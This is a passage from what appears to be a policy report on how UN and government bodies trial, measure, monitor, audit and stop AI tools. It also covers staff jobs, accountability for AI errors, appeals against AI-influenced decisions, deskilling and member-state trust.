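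Australia's Digital Transformation Agency distributed more than 5,765 Copilot licences between January and June 2024 to staff whom their agencies had nominated. Participants estimated that they saved an average of an hour a day, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024). Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* notes that British government programmers reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants, but that the trial's report warned that optimism may have inflated the estimate.

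The Australian Treasury (2025) published a more sober evaluation, which also drew on the views of participants' managers. In a 14-week trial in 2024, 218 staff used Copilot less than expected and found it helpful mainly for basic tasks. But the tool would need to save a mid-level official only about 13 minutes a week to cover its cost, according to Information Age's *Treasury releases Microsoft Copilot trial results*.

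Australia has since built a chat application for its whole public service. The Australian Government's *GovAI Chat* lists a first trial in April 2026, a second in July 2026 and a gradual rollout after that. A gradual rollout allows a proper comparison, because agencies still waiting for the tool can serve as the control group at almost no extra cost.

### What happened when someone watched

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by Britain's Department for Business and Trade, was more thorough than most such evaluations. The department issued 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and asked all the recipients to keep a diary for a week. It received 300 usable diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot.

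For each use, staff noted how long the task took and estimated how long it would have taken without AI. The department then made two corrections. If nobody used the output, it counted the time as lost. If the person had done the task only because they had Copilot, it counted that time as lost too. The corrections made a large difference for some tasks:

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After both corrections |
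|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Together the corrections remove more than half of the hours that staff reported. They may remove slightly too many, because some of the extra tasks were presumably useful. For example, summarising a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up takes time but may spare a colleague from attending. Still, an organisation cannot tell whether AI frees time without also counting the time it takes up.

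The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do short tasks, and an analyst graded the results without knowing who had used AI. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, while non-users took more than 41, and the users' summaries were more accurate. The difference in time on emails was 13 seconds. In Excel, Copilot users took about four and a half minutes longer and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7 for non-users. Yet staff had reported in the diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis.

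With so few people, one unusually good or bad participant could have produced any of these differences. But a larger randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland found a similar pattern. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that 143 staff took part, about 7 per cent of the bank's workforce. With AI, they did 17 per cent better on a task about understanding documents and finished it 34 per cent faster. On a data task, they did 12 per cent worse and were not significantly faster.

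The Irish trial is the strongest of these studies because the bank allocated AI at random and measured the work itself. Its result for documents probably still holds, but its result for data may well be out of date, since AI has become much better at calculation and programming since early 2025. A secretariat that bars AI from statistical work because of this result could be rejecting a good tool, and should repeat the test with a current model.

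### Why the trials reach different conclusions

| Trial | Staff | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000, with 7,115 replies | None | 26 minutes a day, reported |
| DWP | 1,716 users | 2,535 non-users, not randomised | 10 to 19 minutes, reported |
| Department for Business and Trade, diaries | 300 | Users' own estimates | Savings on most tasks, reported |
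| Department for Business and Trade, observation | 6 users | 5 non-users | Better summaries, worse spreadsheets |
| *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* | 143 | Randomised control group | Better on documents, worse on data |

Staff at the Department for Business and Trade saved almost the same amount of time as staff in the cross-government trial, although the department is often cited against the trial because it found no robust evidence that time savings led to higher productivity. Multiplying each corrected saving in the department's diaries by the number of times staff recorded the task gives a little over 600 hours for the week. That is about two hours per person, or roughly 25 minutes per working day.

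The Government Digital Service asked how many minutes people saved by using Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade also wanted to know whether the time saved led to any improvement, and interviewed colleagues without licences, who had noticed none. Some users had spent the time on strategic work, and others had gone to training sessions or for a walk at lunchtime. The department says that productivity was not a main aim of its evaluation and that it collected little data on it. Some headlines implied that the evaluation showed Copilot fails to raise productivity, but it did not show this.

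The average gain also depends on the mix of tasks. An office that mostly summarises reports will see large gains, while one that mostly works with figures may have seen none in 2024. The Government Digital Service reports savings of 9 minutes on scheduling, whereas the Department for Business and Trade found a loss of over half an hour once it counted abandoned attempts. That loss is based on diary entries from at most 14 people.

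Checking is the biggest gap in all the self-reported figures. Some DWP users said that verifying Copilot's output took up all the time it had saved. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade spent less time than usual checking 51 per cent of the emails and 48 per cent of the meeting summaries they recorded. The drafts may have been cleaner, or staff may have trusted them too easily, in which case later errors will offset part of the time saved.

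Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* reports that nine of the 12 organisations in the cross-government trial of Copilot continued their licences. Microsoft sells the product, but the claim is easy to check and plausible, since 82 per cent of users did not want to give it up. These figures are good evidence that users like Copilot and much weaker evidence of its effect on output, although a tool that staff like might still be worth buying.

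No international organisation appears to have published a trial that measures what its staff produce with and without AI. The closest is a World Bank experiment, reported in *How Do Organizations Learn*, in which Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma shared research on the effects of generative AI with either senior or junior staff and tracked how it spread. The research spread further when senior staff received it. According to the registration, *AI at the World Bank* (2026), they randomised across 511 divisions between November 2023 and January 2024, and the main outcome was attitudes to AI.

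The World Bank experiment randomised 511 divisions to study opinions, so it provides no evidence about productivity. It does refute the common objection that an international organisation is too political or too complicated for a randomised trial, and the Bank could use the same method to allocate AI licences.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A secretariat has 1,000 licences at $360 each per year, and an hour of staff time costs it $60. Users save 25 minutes a day before checking, spend 8 minutes checking AI output and 5 minutes correcting it, and need 10 hours of training a year. With 220 working days:

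net hours = (25 − 8 − 5) × 220 ÷ 60 − 10 = 34 hours a year

At $60 an hour, 34 hours is worth $2,040. After the licence, each user brings a net benefit of $1,680.

This assumes that people put all the time they save to good use. If only a quarter becomes useful work, the benefit falls to $150. The result is even more sensitive to the first number. If users really save 15 minutes and merely feel as though they save 25, the organisation loses money:

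| | Everything as reported | A quarter of the time put to use | Real saving of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per day, before checking | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Checking and correcting | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Net hours per year, after training | 34 | 34 | −2.7 |
| Value of the time | $2,040 | $510 | −$160 |
| Licence | $360 | $360 | $360 |
| **Net benefit per person** | **$1,680** | **$150** | **−$520** |

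The licence is the smallest item in this calculation. It pays for itself if it saves a net six hours a year, or about eight minutes a week, which is comparable to the Australian Treasury's 13 minutes. Checking and correcting cost almost $2,900 per person, eight times as much as the licence. Managers would often gain more from finding out which tasks need the most correction, and stopping the use of AI for them, than from spending months negotiating a discount on licences.

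When reporting in a survey how much time they saved, some people subtract the time they spent checking and others do not. Surveys should therefore have separate questions about the time spent producing the draft, checking it and correcting it, so that evaluators do not deduct the same minutes twice.

Averages also do not show how many people hardly use the tool. At the Department for Business and Trade, about 64 per cent of licence holders used Copilot in a given week and 30 per cent on a given working day. If 300 of the secretariat's 1,000 users never open the assistant, it spends $108,000 a year on unused licences. Moving a licence to a colleague after two idle months is an easy saving, provided that staff do not send pointless prompts just to keep their licences.

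Converting the hours saved into posts is reasonable only where AI takes over a large part of one job, such as transcribing meetings. The 34,000 hours that 1,000 people save equal about 21 full-time jobs, but each person saves only nine minutes a day. An organisation can't abolish 21 posts and have the remaining staff absorb the work in those minutes.

The calculation should also include rare, serious errors. Suppose each person uses AI for 100 documents a year, and one document in 5,000 contains a mistake that takes colleagues 200 hours to correct. Among 1,000 staff, that is 20 mistakes and 4,000 hours a year, or four hours per person, so the net saving falls from 34 hours to 30. But if a mistake makes a government lose trust in the secretariat, the harm can't be measured in hours. It is better to leave such harm out of the calculation and treat it as a reason to stop using the tool.

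### Keeping watch after launch

A tool that passed its trial in March can be worse by September because the supplier has changed the model, staff have found new uses for it, or reviewers have stopped reading carefully. Repeating the impact assessment will reveal some of these problems, but months may pass between assessments.

The CEB's model policy framework includes a risk register, a running list of what could go wrong with each use and what the organisation is doing about it. Many organisations have registers that nobody opens between audits. An entry is more useful if it contains a number that someone has to update. For a tool that summarises meetings, it might look like this:

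- **Risk:** the summary gives a statement to the wrong delegation.
- **Owner:** the head of the meetings unit.
- **Measure:** the meeting's secretary checks every attribution against the recording.
- **Indicator:** wrong attributions per 100 summaries, each month.
- **Limit:** above 2, the unit checks the tool; above 5, or after any complaint from a government, it suspends it.

To measure results, the organisation needs logs that record which version of the model wrote each summary, what staff changed, and who received the final text. If it keeps only the corrected text, it cannot tell whether the tool is improving or staff are correcting more. Logs can also contain confidential material and reveal how individuals work, so they need the same protection as the documents being summarised and a date for deletion.

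As well as monitoring everyday use, the organisation should keep a fixed set of documents with known correct answers and run them through the tool every month and after every update. Errors in everyday use can fall just because that month's documents were easier. The set must be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. A rise from 5 to 12 errors in a set of 100 documents could be due to chance, but a rise from 15 to 36 in a set of 300 is very unlikely to be. Staff should replace some of the documents from time to time and never give the set to the supplier, who could adjust the tool to pass the test.

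People other than the developers should do this testing. Developers tend to try the cases they had in mind when they built the tool, and they have a stake in keeping it in use. In a small agency, the only people who understand the chatbot may be the three who helped build it. Two agencies in that position could test each other's tools, which would take each a few days a year.

When something goes wrong, staff need to know whom to call, and that person needs to be able to switch the tool off the same day. The unit then has to find every output that the fault may have affected. If a model update on 3 May caused wrong attributions in summaries and someone noticed on 20 June, the unit has to recheck all the summaries from those seven weeks, correct the wrong ones and tell the people who received them. Without version numbers in the logs, it would have to recheck every summary the tool had produced.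 Staff should also report near misses, such as a wrong attribution that the secretary caught, because these are far more common than published errors and reveal the same faults.

Decommissioning means retiring a tool in an orderly way. The organisation has to withdraw the tool's access to files and mailboxes, retrieve its own records from the supplier, have the supplier delete its copies, and find out which other systems depend on the tool. It should keep the logs for as long as anyone might question a decision that the tool influenced. Most importantly, people will have to do the work again, so the decommissioning plan should name them while they still remember how to do it.

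### What the auditors have examined

The fullest recent account of the UN Secretariat's digital tools is *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026), by the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which audits, inspects and evaluates the Secretariat from within. OIOS asked 38 entities for their digital initiatives since 2020, and 37 of them submitted a total of 1,217. Most were dashboards, workflow systems and similar tools. About 18 (1.5 per cent) were AI-assisted, so the findings mainly describe the Secretariat's habits with digital tools in general, which it brings to AI.

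Measurement habits are poor. OIOS looked closely at 28 initiatives and found that most relied on basic counts of user activity and occasional feedback. Staff in charge of seven said they had no clear performance indicators, and only two mentioned a survey or evaluation. Activity counts show whether people use a tool, but not how well it works. An assistant that people have to ask four times would score higher than one that gives the right answer at once.

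Among 1,453 staff who answered a survey question about the effects of digital tools, 89 per cent nonetheless said they had observed time savings and 42 per cent cost savings. They may well be right, since automating a paper form usually saves time. But OIOS concluded that the benefits were hard to quantify, and suggested a measurement system for the whole Secretariat that covers both efficiency and results, such as the decisions that a tool informed.

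OIOS found that initiatives led by the central technology office and listed in its multi-year plan have a performance tracker. The weakness is mostly in tools that departments build for themselves, often with temporary donor money. This matters for AI because many of the Secretariat's AI pilots come from departments.

Other auditors have produced less. The Board of Auditors' concern about relying on single suppliers applies to AI, but it is about contracts. The Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that reviews the whole UN system, has included a review of the governance, management and oversight of digital transformation in its 2026 programme, according to UN Today. That review could be the first to compare how agencies supervise AI, if the inspectors look beyond strategies and committees.

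The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) lists 29 internal audits completed for 2025, none with AI in its title. One examined Arachne+, the Commission's data-mining tool for detecting risks in EU spending. The auditors also finished six advisory projects, which the document does not describe and which may have covered AI. The Commission's *Annual report to the Discharge Authority on internal audits* (2026) says that IT project management and cybersecurity management need strengthening. Both matter for AI, but auditing them does not test whether a particular chatbot gives correct answers.

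The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances from outside the Commission, published a special report on AI in 2024. The report criticised the EU's investment in AI and the coordination of its policies, as heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* describes, but did not cover the institutions' own use of AI. In its *ECA AI Strategy 2026-2030*, the court plans to adopt new requirements for auditing AI as they appear and to automate some of its own audit work.

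Auditors are partly waiting for standards, but they could start with simple checks. For each of ten AI tools in use, they could ask for the baseline, the latest test results, the name of the person responsible and a demonstration of how to switch the tool off. An office that cannot produce these within a week does not have the tool under control, regardless of its policy.

### What makes organisations stop

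OIOS mentions that entities discontinued some of their digital initiatives after testing or a first rollout, but does not name them. It also describes tools that stagnated or ended because project funding ran out. Donor funding schedules are a poor basis for deciding which tools to keep, because they may not reflect whether a tool is useful. Better-documented cases come from national governments, and the reason for stopping a tool in these cases was usually security or the law.

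In March 2024 the administration of the US House of Representatives barred staff from using Copilot. Its cybersecurity office had judged that the tool could leak House data to cloud services that the House had not approved. The House did not need to measure Copilot's usefulness first, because no saving would have justified a leak. In September 2025 the House announced that staff would receive a version with stronger data protection. The suspension worked well because it was quick, had a stated reason and ended when that reason no longer applied.

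Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than modern AI, took far longer to stop. It calculated debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal rejected individual debts because this calculation did not prove that the person owed anything. The government did not appeal, and continued to issue such debts to others. In November 2019, with a case before the Federal Court, it stopped relying on averaged income alone. The court then declared the debt in that case unlawful, and the government later refunded hundreds of thousands of debts.

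The information that should have stopped Robodebt was available more than two years before the scheme ended. The scheme had no rule that would suspend it after a certain number of debts were overturned, until someone had explained why. An international organisation needs such rules more than a government does, because no national court can force it to stop using a tool.

It is best to write the rules for stopping a tool before launch, when nobody's reputation depends on it yet. WHO's pass mark for AI interpretation is a useful model. Once a tool is in use, the official on duty should be able to suspend it without anyone else's approval, and restarting it should require the risk owner's signature and a new test. A mistaken suspension only slows work for a few days, so the official should not have to defend it as though it had done more harm.

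## Jobs, responsibility and appeal for staff

On 24 November 2026, journalists at the UN's daily press briefing asked the spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, whether AI is replacing staff. He said the UN is not adopting AI "with the aim of eliminating jobs" and that a human is always in the loop. When they pressed him, he mentioned a staff cut of about 20 per cent the year before and added that technology has led to the elimination of posts, "whether in newsrooms or whether in the organization", as Deen reports.

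A week later Naïma Abdellaoui, a reviser and staff representative in Geneva, published a reply that quotes only part of that remark. The full remark is about technology in general, so it is not an admission that the UN has lost posts to AI. But Dujarric did include the UN, and a tool can eliminate posts even if nobody bought it for that purpose.

Abdellaoui argues that AI can displace jobs without any dismissals. When translators retire, the UN leaves their posts empty, recruits fewer people and expects the remaining staff to do more, assuming that technology will fill the gap. Translators who approve more machine text under tighter deadlines then take the blame for systems they do not control.

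Staff representatives have different complaints. Ian Richards, the president of the Geneva staff union, told Deen that AI makes staff more productive without necessarily replacing them, and that the UN should learn from the World Bank, which is "well ahead". Richards mainly wants better tools, while Abdellaoui wants the UN to reconsider AI wherever it could harm employment or professional integrity. Palitha Kohona, a former chief of the UN's Treaty Section, told Deen that many staff will become redundant and that the UN should accept this and plan for it carefully. Kohona no longer speaks for the UN, but many staff suspect their managers of thinking the same.

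### AI or the budget

Lack of money explains most of the lost posts. Dujarric's 20 per cent is close to the cut in the 2026 budget. The Secretary-General's revised proposal for that budget left 11,594 posts, according to the UN's *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* of 1 December 2025. *UN will cut 2026 budget by $577m by slashing workforce* reports António Guterres as saying that about 18 per cent of posts were already vacant because the UN could not pay to replace people who had left. The International Labour Organization (ILO) approved 73 further job cuts in September 2026 because the United States was withholding funds, according to Langrand (2026) in *Daily Brief*.

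Similarly, the staff federation FICSA's *Report of the Standing Committee on Human Resources Management* (2026) attributes the reductions to budget pressures, efficiency measures and restructuring. In many cases the reductions affected vacant posts, so nobody had to leave.

Abdellaoui is therefore right that jobs are disappearing through unfilled posts. The evidence that AI is the cause is much weaker, because an organisation that has run out of cash would have left the same posts empty even without AI. "Efficiency measures" could include AI, but the federation does not say how many posts those measures account for.

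AI probably has more influence on what happens after a staff cut than on the cut itself. A manager who has lost three of twelve staff can tell member states that the office will produce less, or promise the same output with the help of AI. Member states will prefer the promise, but a manager who makes it will find it hard to ask for the three posts back if the money returns. This effect would not appear in the 2026 figures.

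The UN could estimate AI's share of the fall in posts by comparing jobs that AI can partly do with jobs that it can't. In an invented example, translation posts fall by 26 per cent and posts for guards and building staff by 18 per cent. If shorter documents and fewer meetings explain 5 of the 8 percentage points between them, AI or the expectation of AI might explain the other 3. The Secretariat could make the estimate more reliable by publishing the reason for each vacancy and who now does the work.

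### What staff can negotiate

Under the UN's Staff Regulations, the Secretary-General must keep in contact with staff about their working conditions and set up joint bodies of staff and managers. Except in emergencies, staff representatives can comment on new instructions about working conditions before they take effect. But the joint bodies only advise the Secretary-General, who may reject their advice. The Secretariat has no collective bargaining, in which staff and management sign an agreement that management cannot change alone. Abdellaoui considers this the main reason why staff get so little of the benefit from AI.

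Bargaining would give staff less than this suggests, because member states make many of the decisions. The General Assembly sets pay and approves posts. It also raised the translators' productivity standard, and no agreement with management could have prevented that. The department itself chose the higher standard for self-revision, so translators could have negotiated over it.

International organisations can bargain with their staff. The ILO, for example, signed a recognition agreement with its staff union in 2000 and has negotiated collective agreements since. It is still cutting jobs because of unpaid member state dues, and the union can negotiate only who leaves and on what terms.

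The federations have asked for less than Abdellaoui. Two of them, FICSA and UNISERV, joined about twenty organisations on the Chief Executives Board's task force that prepared the model policy framework. *HLCM Task Force on the use of AI in the UN System*, by Mohd Razali and Eales, reports that FICSA asked for retraining, consultation with staff at large, and attention to how AI affects managers' decisions and appeals. FICSA also pointed out that most task force members came from IT and legal departments. The co-chairs received its input favourably, but the framework that followed is not binding.

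In February 2026 FICSA's committee on human resources said that management should not use AI to justify cutting posts and considerably increasing workloads. It also acknowledged that AI helps with minutes, drafting and accessibility. The committee proposed a common reference document for staff representatives and a programme of workshops whose participants would then train their colleagues. These are sensible preparations for negotiation, but they do not yet include a specific demand, such as a minimum time for checking AI output.

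Abdellaoui's demands are more specific. They include independent assessments of the effects on employment and health, binding negotiations before decisions that affect staffing, and the replacement of staff who retire. The last is the weakest, because it would protect posts whether or not the work was still needed, and the UN lacks the money to fill them. The demand for independently verified productivity standards for each language is much stronger, because it would cost little and the Secretary-General could agree to it without giving up any authority.

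Canada's federal unions have obtained some of what UN staff are asking for. The main collective agreements between the Treasury Board and the Public Service Alliance of Canada have an article on technological change. If a change will significantly affect employment or working conditions, the employer must notify the union in writing months ahead, estimate how many employees the change will affect, and consult the union. It must also make every reasonable effort to train those who need new skills, during working hours and at no cost to them.

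A separate part of the agreements protects permanent employees whose jobs disappear. They receive either a guaranteed job offer or a choice of options, such as a year's priority for other posts, a cash payment or help with the cost of education. The protection applies when the employer no longer needs their services because of a lack of work or the end of a function. Employees therefore don't have to prove whether they lost their jobs because of AI or the budget, which helps them because the two causes are hard to separate.

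The Canadian duty to notify works well when a department installs a new system on a known date, but less well when staff gradually start using a chatbot and managers then leave posts empty.

UN staff have some protection when the Secretariat abolishes posts. The Staff Rules set the order in which it should retain people, starting with those on continuing appointments, and managers must make a genuine effort to find them other suitable posts. But many staff have fixed-term contracts, which give no right to renewal. Consultants have even less protection. FICSA notes that some agreements between organisations and staff associations exclude them, so the people easiest to replace with AI often have nobody to negotiate for them.

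### Who answers for an AI error

Under the UN Secretariat's guidance on AI tools, dated 5 March 2025, staff "remain accountable" for the quality, accuracy and appropriateness of what they produce with generative AI, and are responsible for verifying it (UN, 2025). The guidance does not mention a manager's responsibility for the workload or the responsibility of the office that approved the tool.

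Suppose a political officer prepares a briefing with an approved chatbot. The briefing cites a General Assembly resolution that does not exist, and an ambassador reads it out in a meeting. It is reasonable, as a starting point, to hold the officer responsible, because anyone can look up a resolution in a minute.

Now suppose that the officer had to finish nine briefings that day because two colleagues had left and their manager had promised the usual output. The technology office had also approved the chatbot although its own tests had found a false reference in one briefing out of twenty. The officer, the manager and the technology office could each have prevented the error, but the rules are clear only about the officer:

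| Who | What they control | What the rules require | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer who signed | Checking the text | Accountability for the output | How much checking is enough when time is short |
| The manager who set the workload | The time for checking | A general duty to answer for decisions | Whether ordering more than anyone can check is a fault |
| The office that approved the tool | Testing, conditions and suspension | The UN's 2022 Principles say people or organisations must be responsible | Which official answers for a bad approval |

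The general duty in the table comes from General Assembly resolution 64/259 of 2010, which defines accountability as the obligation of the Secretariat and its staff to answer for all their decisions and actions. Formally, this covers the manager and the technology office, but in practice an investigation is likely to begin with the person whose name is on the document and may not extend to anyone else.

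The consequences depend on how serious the fault is. Under the Staff Rules, the UN can make staff repay a financial loss only if their misconduct was wilful, reckless or grossly negligent. An honest mistake in a briefing would more likely lead to a poor appraisal. The rules on leaks are stricter. Staff may enter unclassified and confidential data in Copilot Chat but not strictly confidential data, and the UN warns that unauthorised disclosure may count as misconduct.

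An organisation could share responsibility more fairly with a rule about warnings. If the officer tells the manager in writing that there is no time to check nine briefings, and the manager orders them sent anyway, the manager would become responsible for errors that a proper check would have caught. Similarly, a manager who reports repeated false references to the technology office would pass responsibility to that office until it fixes or suspends the tool. Officers would still answer for errors they had time to find.

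Such a rule would require protection for those who use it. The UN's whistle-blower policy protects staff who report misconduct or cooperate with audits and investigations. Approving a poor tool is usually bad judgement rather than misconduct, so the policy may not protect a translator who keeps rejecting the tool's output. Abdellaoui's proposed right to reject unreliable output without retaliation would cover such cases. Managers would get less output in the short term, but they would learn sooner which tools do not work.

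### Challenging a rejection

Recruitment shows how far staff can challenge a decision that AI influenced. Suppose a UN official applies for a more senior post, and a screening tool recommends rejection because it overlooked three years of relevant experience. A recruiter accepts the recommendation without opening the application.

The official needs to know that AI played a part in the decision. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) call for people to be told this and given reasons they can understand, but the principles are not binding, and a standard rejection message does not mention software. Without this notice, the other remedies are of little use, because an official who assumes that a recruiter read the application has little reason to complain.

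The reasons also have to be specific enough to dispute, which a bare score of 61 points is not. If the organisation writes, "The post requires seven years of budget experience and we found four in your application", the official can point to the three years it missed.

Under the model policy framework, organisations should have a procedure for complaints about AI. In an organisation with such a procedure, the official could ask for a person to read the application again, which would be the quickest solution. The Secretariat's AI policy, however, was still a draft in early 2026. A complaint to a technology office also does not extend the deadlines for a formal challenge, so an official who waits for an answer could lose the right to go to the tribunal.

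The formal route in the UN has strict time limits:

1. The official has 60 days after learning of the decision to request a management evaluation, in which another part of the administration reviews it.
2. The administration has 30 days to reply at headquarters in New York, or 45 days elsewhere.
3. The official then has 90 days to apply to the UN Dispute Tribunal.
4. Either side can take the judgment to the UN Appeals Tribunal within 60 days.

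Proof is the main difficulty. In *Rolland v. Secretary-General* (2011), the Appeals Tribunal confirmed that official acts are presumed to be regular. Once the administration makes a minimal showing that it gave a candidate full and fair consideration, the candidate must prove the contrary by clear and convincing evidence. If the only evidence of what happened is in the tool's logs, the candidate cannot meet that standard without them. An organisation that uses AI in recruitment should therefore keep each recommendation, the version of the tool and a record of whether anyone opened the application. If it cannot produce these, the tribunal would have good reason to doubt that it considered the candidate fairly.

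An official who wins a case may still not get the job. The Dispute Tribunal can cancel the decision, but in cases about appointments it must also set a sum that the administration may pay instead. Compensation is normally limited to two years' net base salary.

External applicants generally can't bring a case, because the tribunal is for current and former staff. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 20 qualified people for a vacancy and 16 are external applicants, only the other four could challenge their rejection there. An organisation could offer the 16 a human rereading on request. This would take little staff time, because few rejected applicants are likely to ask, and it would reveal errors that recruiters have no other way to notice.

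Staff of WHO, ITU and dozens of other organisations go to the ILO Administrative Tribunal instead. They must first use their organisation's internal appeal procedure and then file a complaint within 90 days of the final decision. They cannot appeal the tribunal's judgment to a higher court, although the tribunal can review its own judgments on narrow grounds. Its case law generally gives staff access to the evidence behind a decision against them. This should include an AI-generated ranking or summary if the decision-maker relied on it.

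### AI in a disciplinary case

Disciplinary procedures give UN staff stronger protection. Before imposing a disciplinary measure, the UN must put the allegations in writing, let the staff member respond and tell them they have the right to seek legal help. The staff member can challenge the measure directly before the Dispute Tribunal. The judges examine whether the facts are established and amount to misconduct, whether the measure is proportionate and whether the procedure was fair. Dismissal requires clear and convincing evidence.

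An investigator might use AI to search 40,000 emails and receive a summary stating that a procurement officer leaked a bid. The investigator should give the officer the 30 emails that the tool selected, because the summary may have confused two people or taken a joke literally. The officer should also be able to ask for another search with different terms, because a message that clears the officer could be among the other 39,970.

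Job applicants can also be accused of using AI to cheat. FICSA's committee is concerned that applicants with little knowledge of a field use AI to get jobs. An organisation might run a candidate's written test through software that estimates whether a machine wrote it. Such software sometimes wrongly flags human writing, especially formal prose by people working in a second language. A high score may justify interviewing the candidate about the answers, but it should not be enough to find that the candidate cheated.

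### What judges have decided

*Ovcharenko*, the translators' case about productivity standards, gives little guidance for cases involving a rejected candidate or an accused procurement officer, because the Dispute Tribunal did not have to decide whether AI had treated an individual fairly.

National courts have ruled on older software in public employment. In 2019 Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, ruled in favour of teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to posts far from home, apparently without regard to their preferences and ranking. It held that people must be able to know how such an algorithm works and that judges must be able to review its result in full. A ministry could not use the software as a substitute for giving reasons.

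The school district in Houston, Texas, used statistical scores to decide which teachers to dismiss. A private company calculated the scores with software it kept secret. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable.

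These rulings do not bind the UN or ILO tribunals, which apply their own rules and general principles of law. But the rulings concern the same problem, an employee who must dispute a result without seeing how it was reached. An organisation that buys a recruitment tool should therefore ensure the contract lets it disclose enough about the tool to defend a decision before a tribunal. If the supplier refuses, the organisation should not use the tool for decisions about staff.

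### Whether staff will lose the skill to check

Abdellaoui asks who will supervise the machines if recruitment shrinks and new translators mainly approve AI output. The article gives no evidence that UN translators have already lost skills, but research in other professions makes the concern plausible.

The clearest evidence on beginners comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz straight after the tasks, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent. The group with AI was not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. Such an early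 quiz does not show how the two groups would compare after a year at work.

Experienced people may also lose skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed, so AI may not explain the whole fall.

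However, staff can also learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) followed about 5,000 customer support agents, of whom roughly 1,600 received replies suggested by AI. Access to the suggestions raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and less skilled agents. When the system went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they got it, so they had evidently learned something from the suggestions.

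The results are compatible if learning depends on how people use the tool. Support agents saw an example of a good reply and could watch how the customer reacted. A junior translator who approves a fluent draft gets no such feedback, because nobody points out the ambiguity the draft removed. Training in how to use AI, which FICSA wants and the Secretariat offers, would not provide that feedback.

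A hiring freeze can take years to cause a shortage of experienced staff. Suppose a language section has eight revisers, one retires each year, and a new translator needs eight years to become a reviser. The section recruits one translator a year until 2025 and nobody from 2026 to 2030. Promotions continue until 2033, when the translator recruited in 2025 becomes a reviser. Nobody qualifies from 2034 to 2038, and the number of revisers falls from eight to three. By then, the managers who stopped recruitment to save money will probably have left their posts.

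AI translation is improving so quickly that three revisers could realistically be enough by 2034. But if more are needed, the section cannot train them quickly. Recruiting one translator a year during the freeze, at an invented cost of $120,000 per person per year, would cost $1.8 million over the five years, less the value of the translations they produce. That is a reasonable price for an organisation whose member states argue over single words, because it keeps people who can tell whether a machine translation is right.

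Recruitment only helps if the new staff get to practise translating themselves. A translation section could have juniors translate one document a week without AI, then compare their version with the AI's and discuss the differences with a reviser. Once a year, it could give all its translators a text with planted errors and see whether the newest recruits are getting better at finding them.

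## Reporting to member states and keeping their trust

Member states give a secretariat its tasks, fund it and receive its reports, but their delegates cannot check most of what those reports contain. They have to trust the work, and AI affects several of their reasons for trusting it.

### Why states accept a secretariat's work

Political scientists call this acceptance legitimacy. Tallberg and Zürn, in *The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations* (2019), treat it as an audience's belief that an organisation exercises its authority appropriately. A sound procedure can therefore lack legitimacy if enough delegations believe it is rigged.

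Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's say in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decisions solve their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between. In these terms, a state has three reasons to accept a secretariat's report: member states asked for it, officials prepared it fairly and openly, and it is correct and useful.

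AI can help a secretariat keep to its mandate, the task that states have given it. When ACABQ examined the Secretary-General's latest report on technology, it found several requests from two earlier General Assembly resolutions unanswered. A language model could compare a draft with the resolutions and list such gaps in minutes. But a model asked to report progress may also take the secretariat beyond its mandate by adding recommendations that no state requested, and officials may leave them in because they sound sensible.

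The effect on procedure is also mixed. A model can apply the same template to the sixtieth government's reply as to the first, while a tired official may not. But if a delegate asks why a summary omits a paragraph of their government's reply, the official who wrote the summary can explain why. A model will also give an explanation, but it may have little to do with how the model wrote the summary.

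In February 2026, the developing countries and the EU both asked the Fifth Committee for documents on time and in all official languages. AI could speed up the production of these documents, but a government will probably not care that a report was on time if it shows the country's border in the wrong place.

Barnett and Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004) argues that international bureaucracies owe part of their authority to appearing impersonal and technical. A secretariat may therefore be tempted to present an AI analysis as neutral because no official wrote it. This is risky because officials still choose the model, the question and the documents, and a delegation that dislikes the result will ask about those choices.

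### Control through the budget

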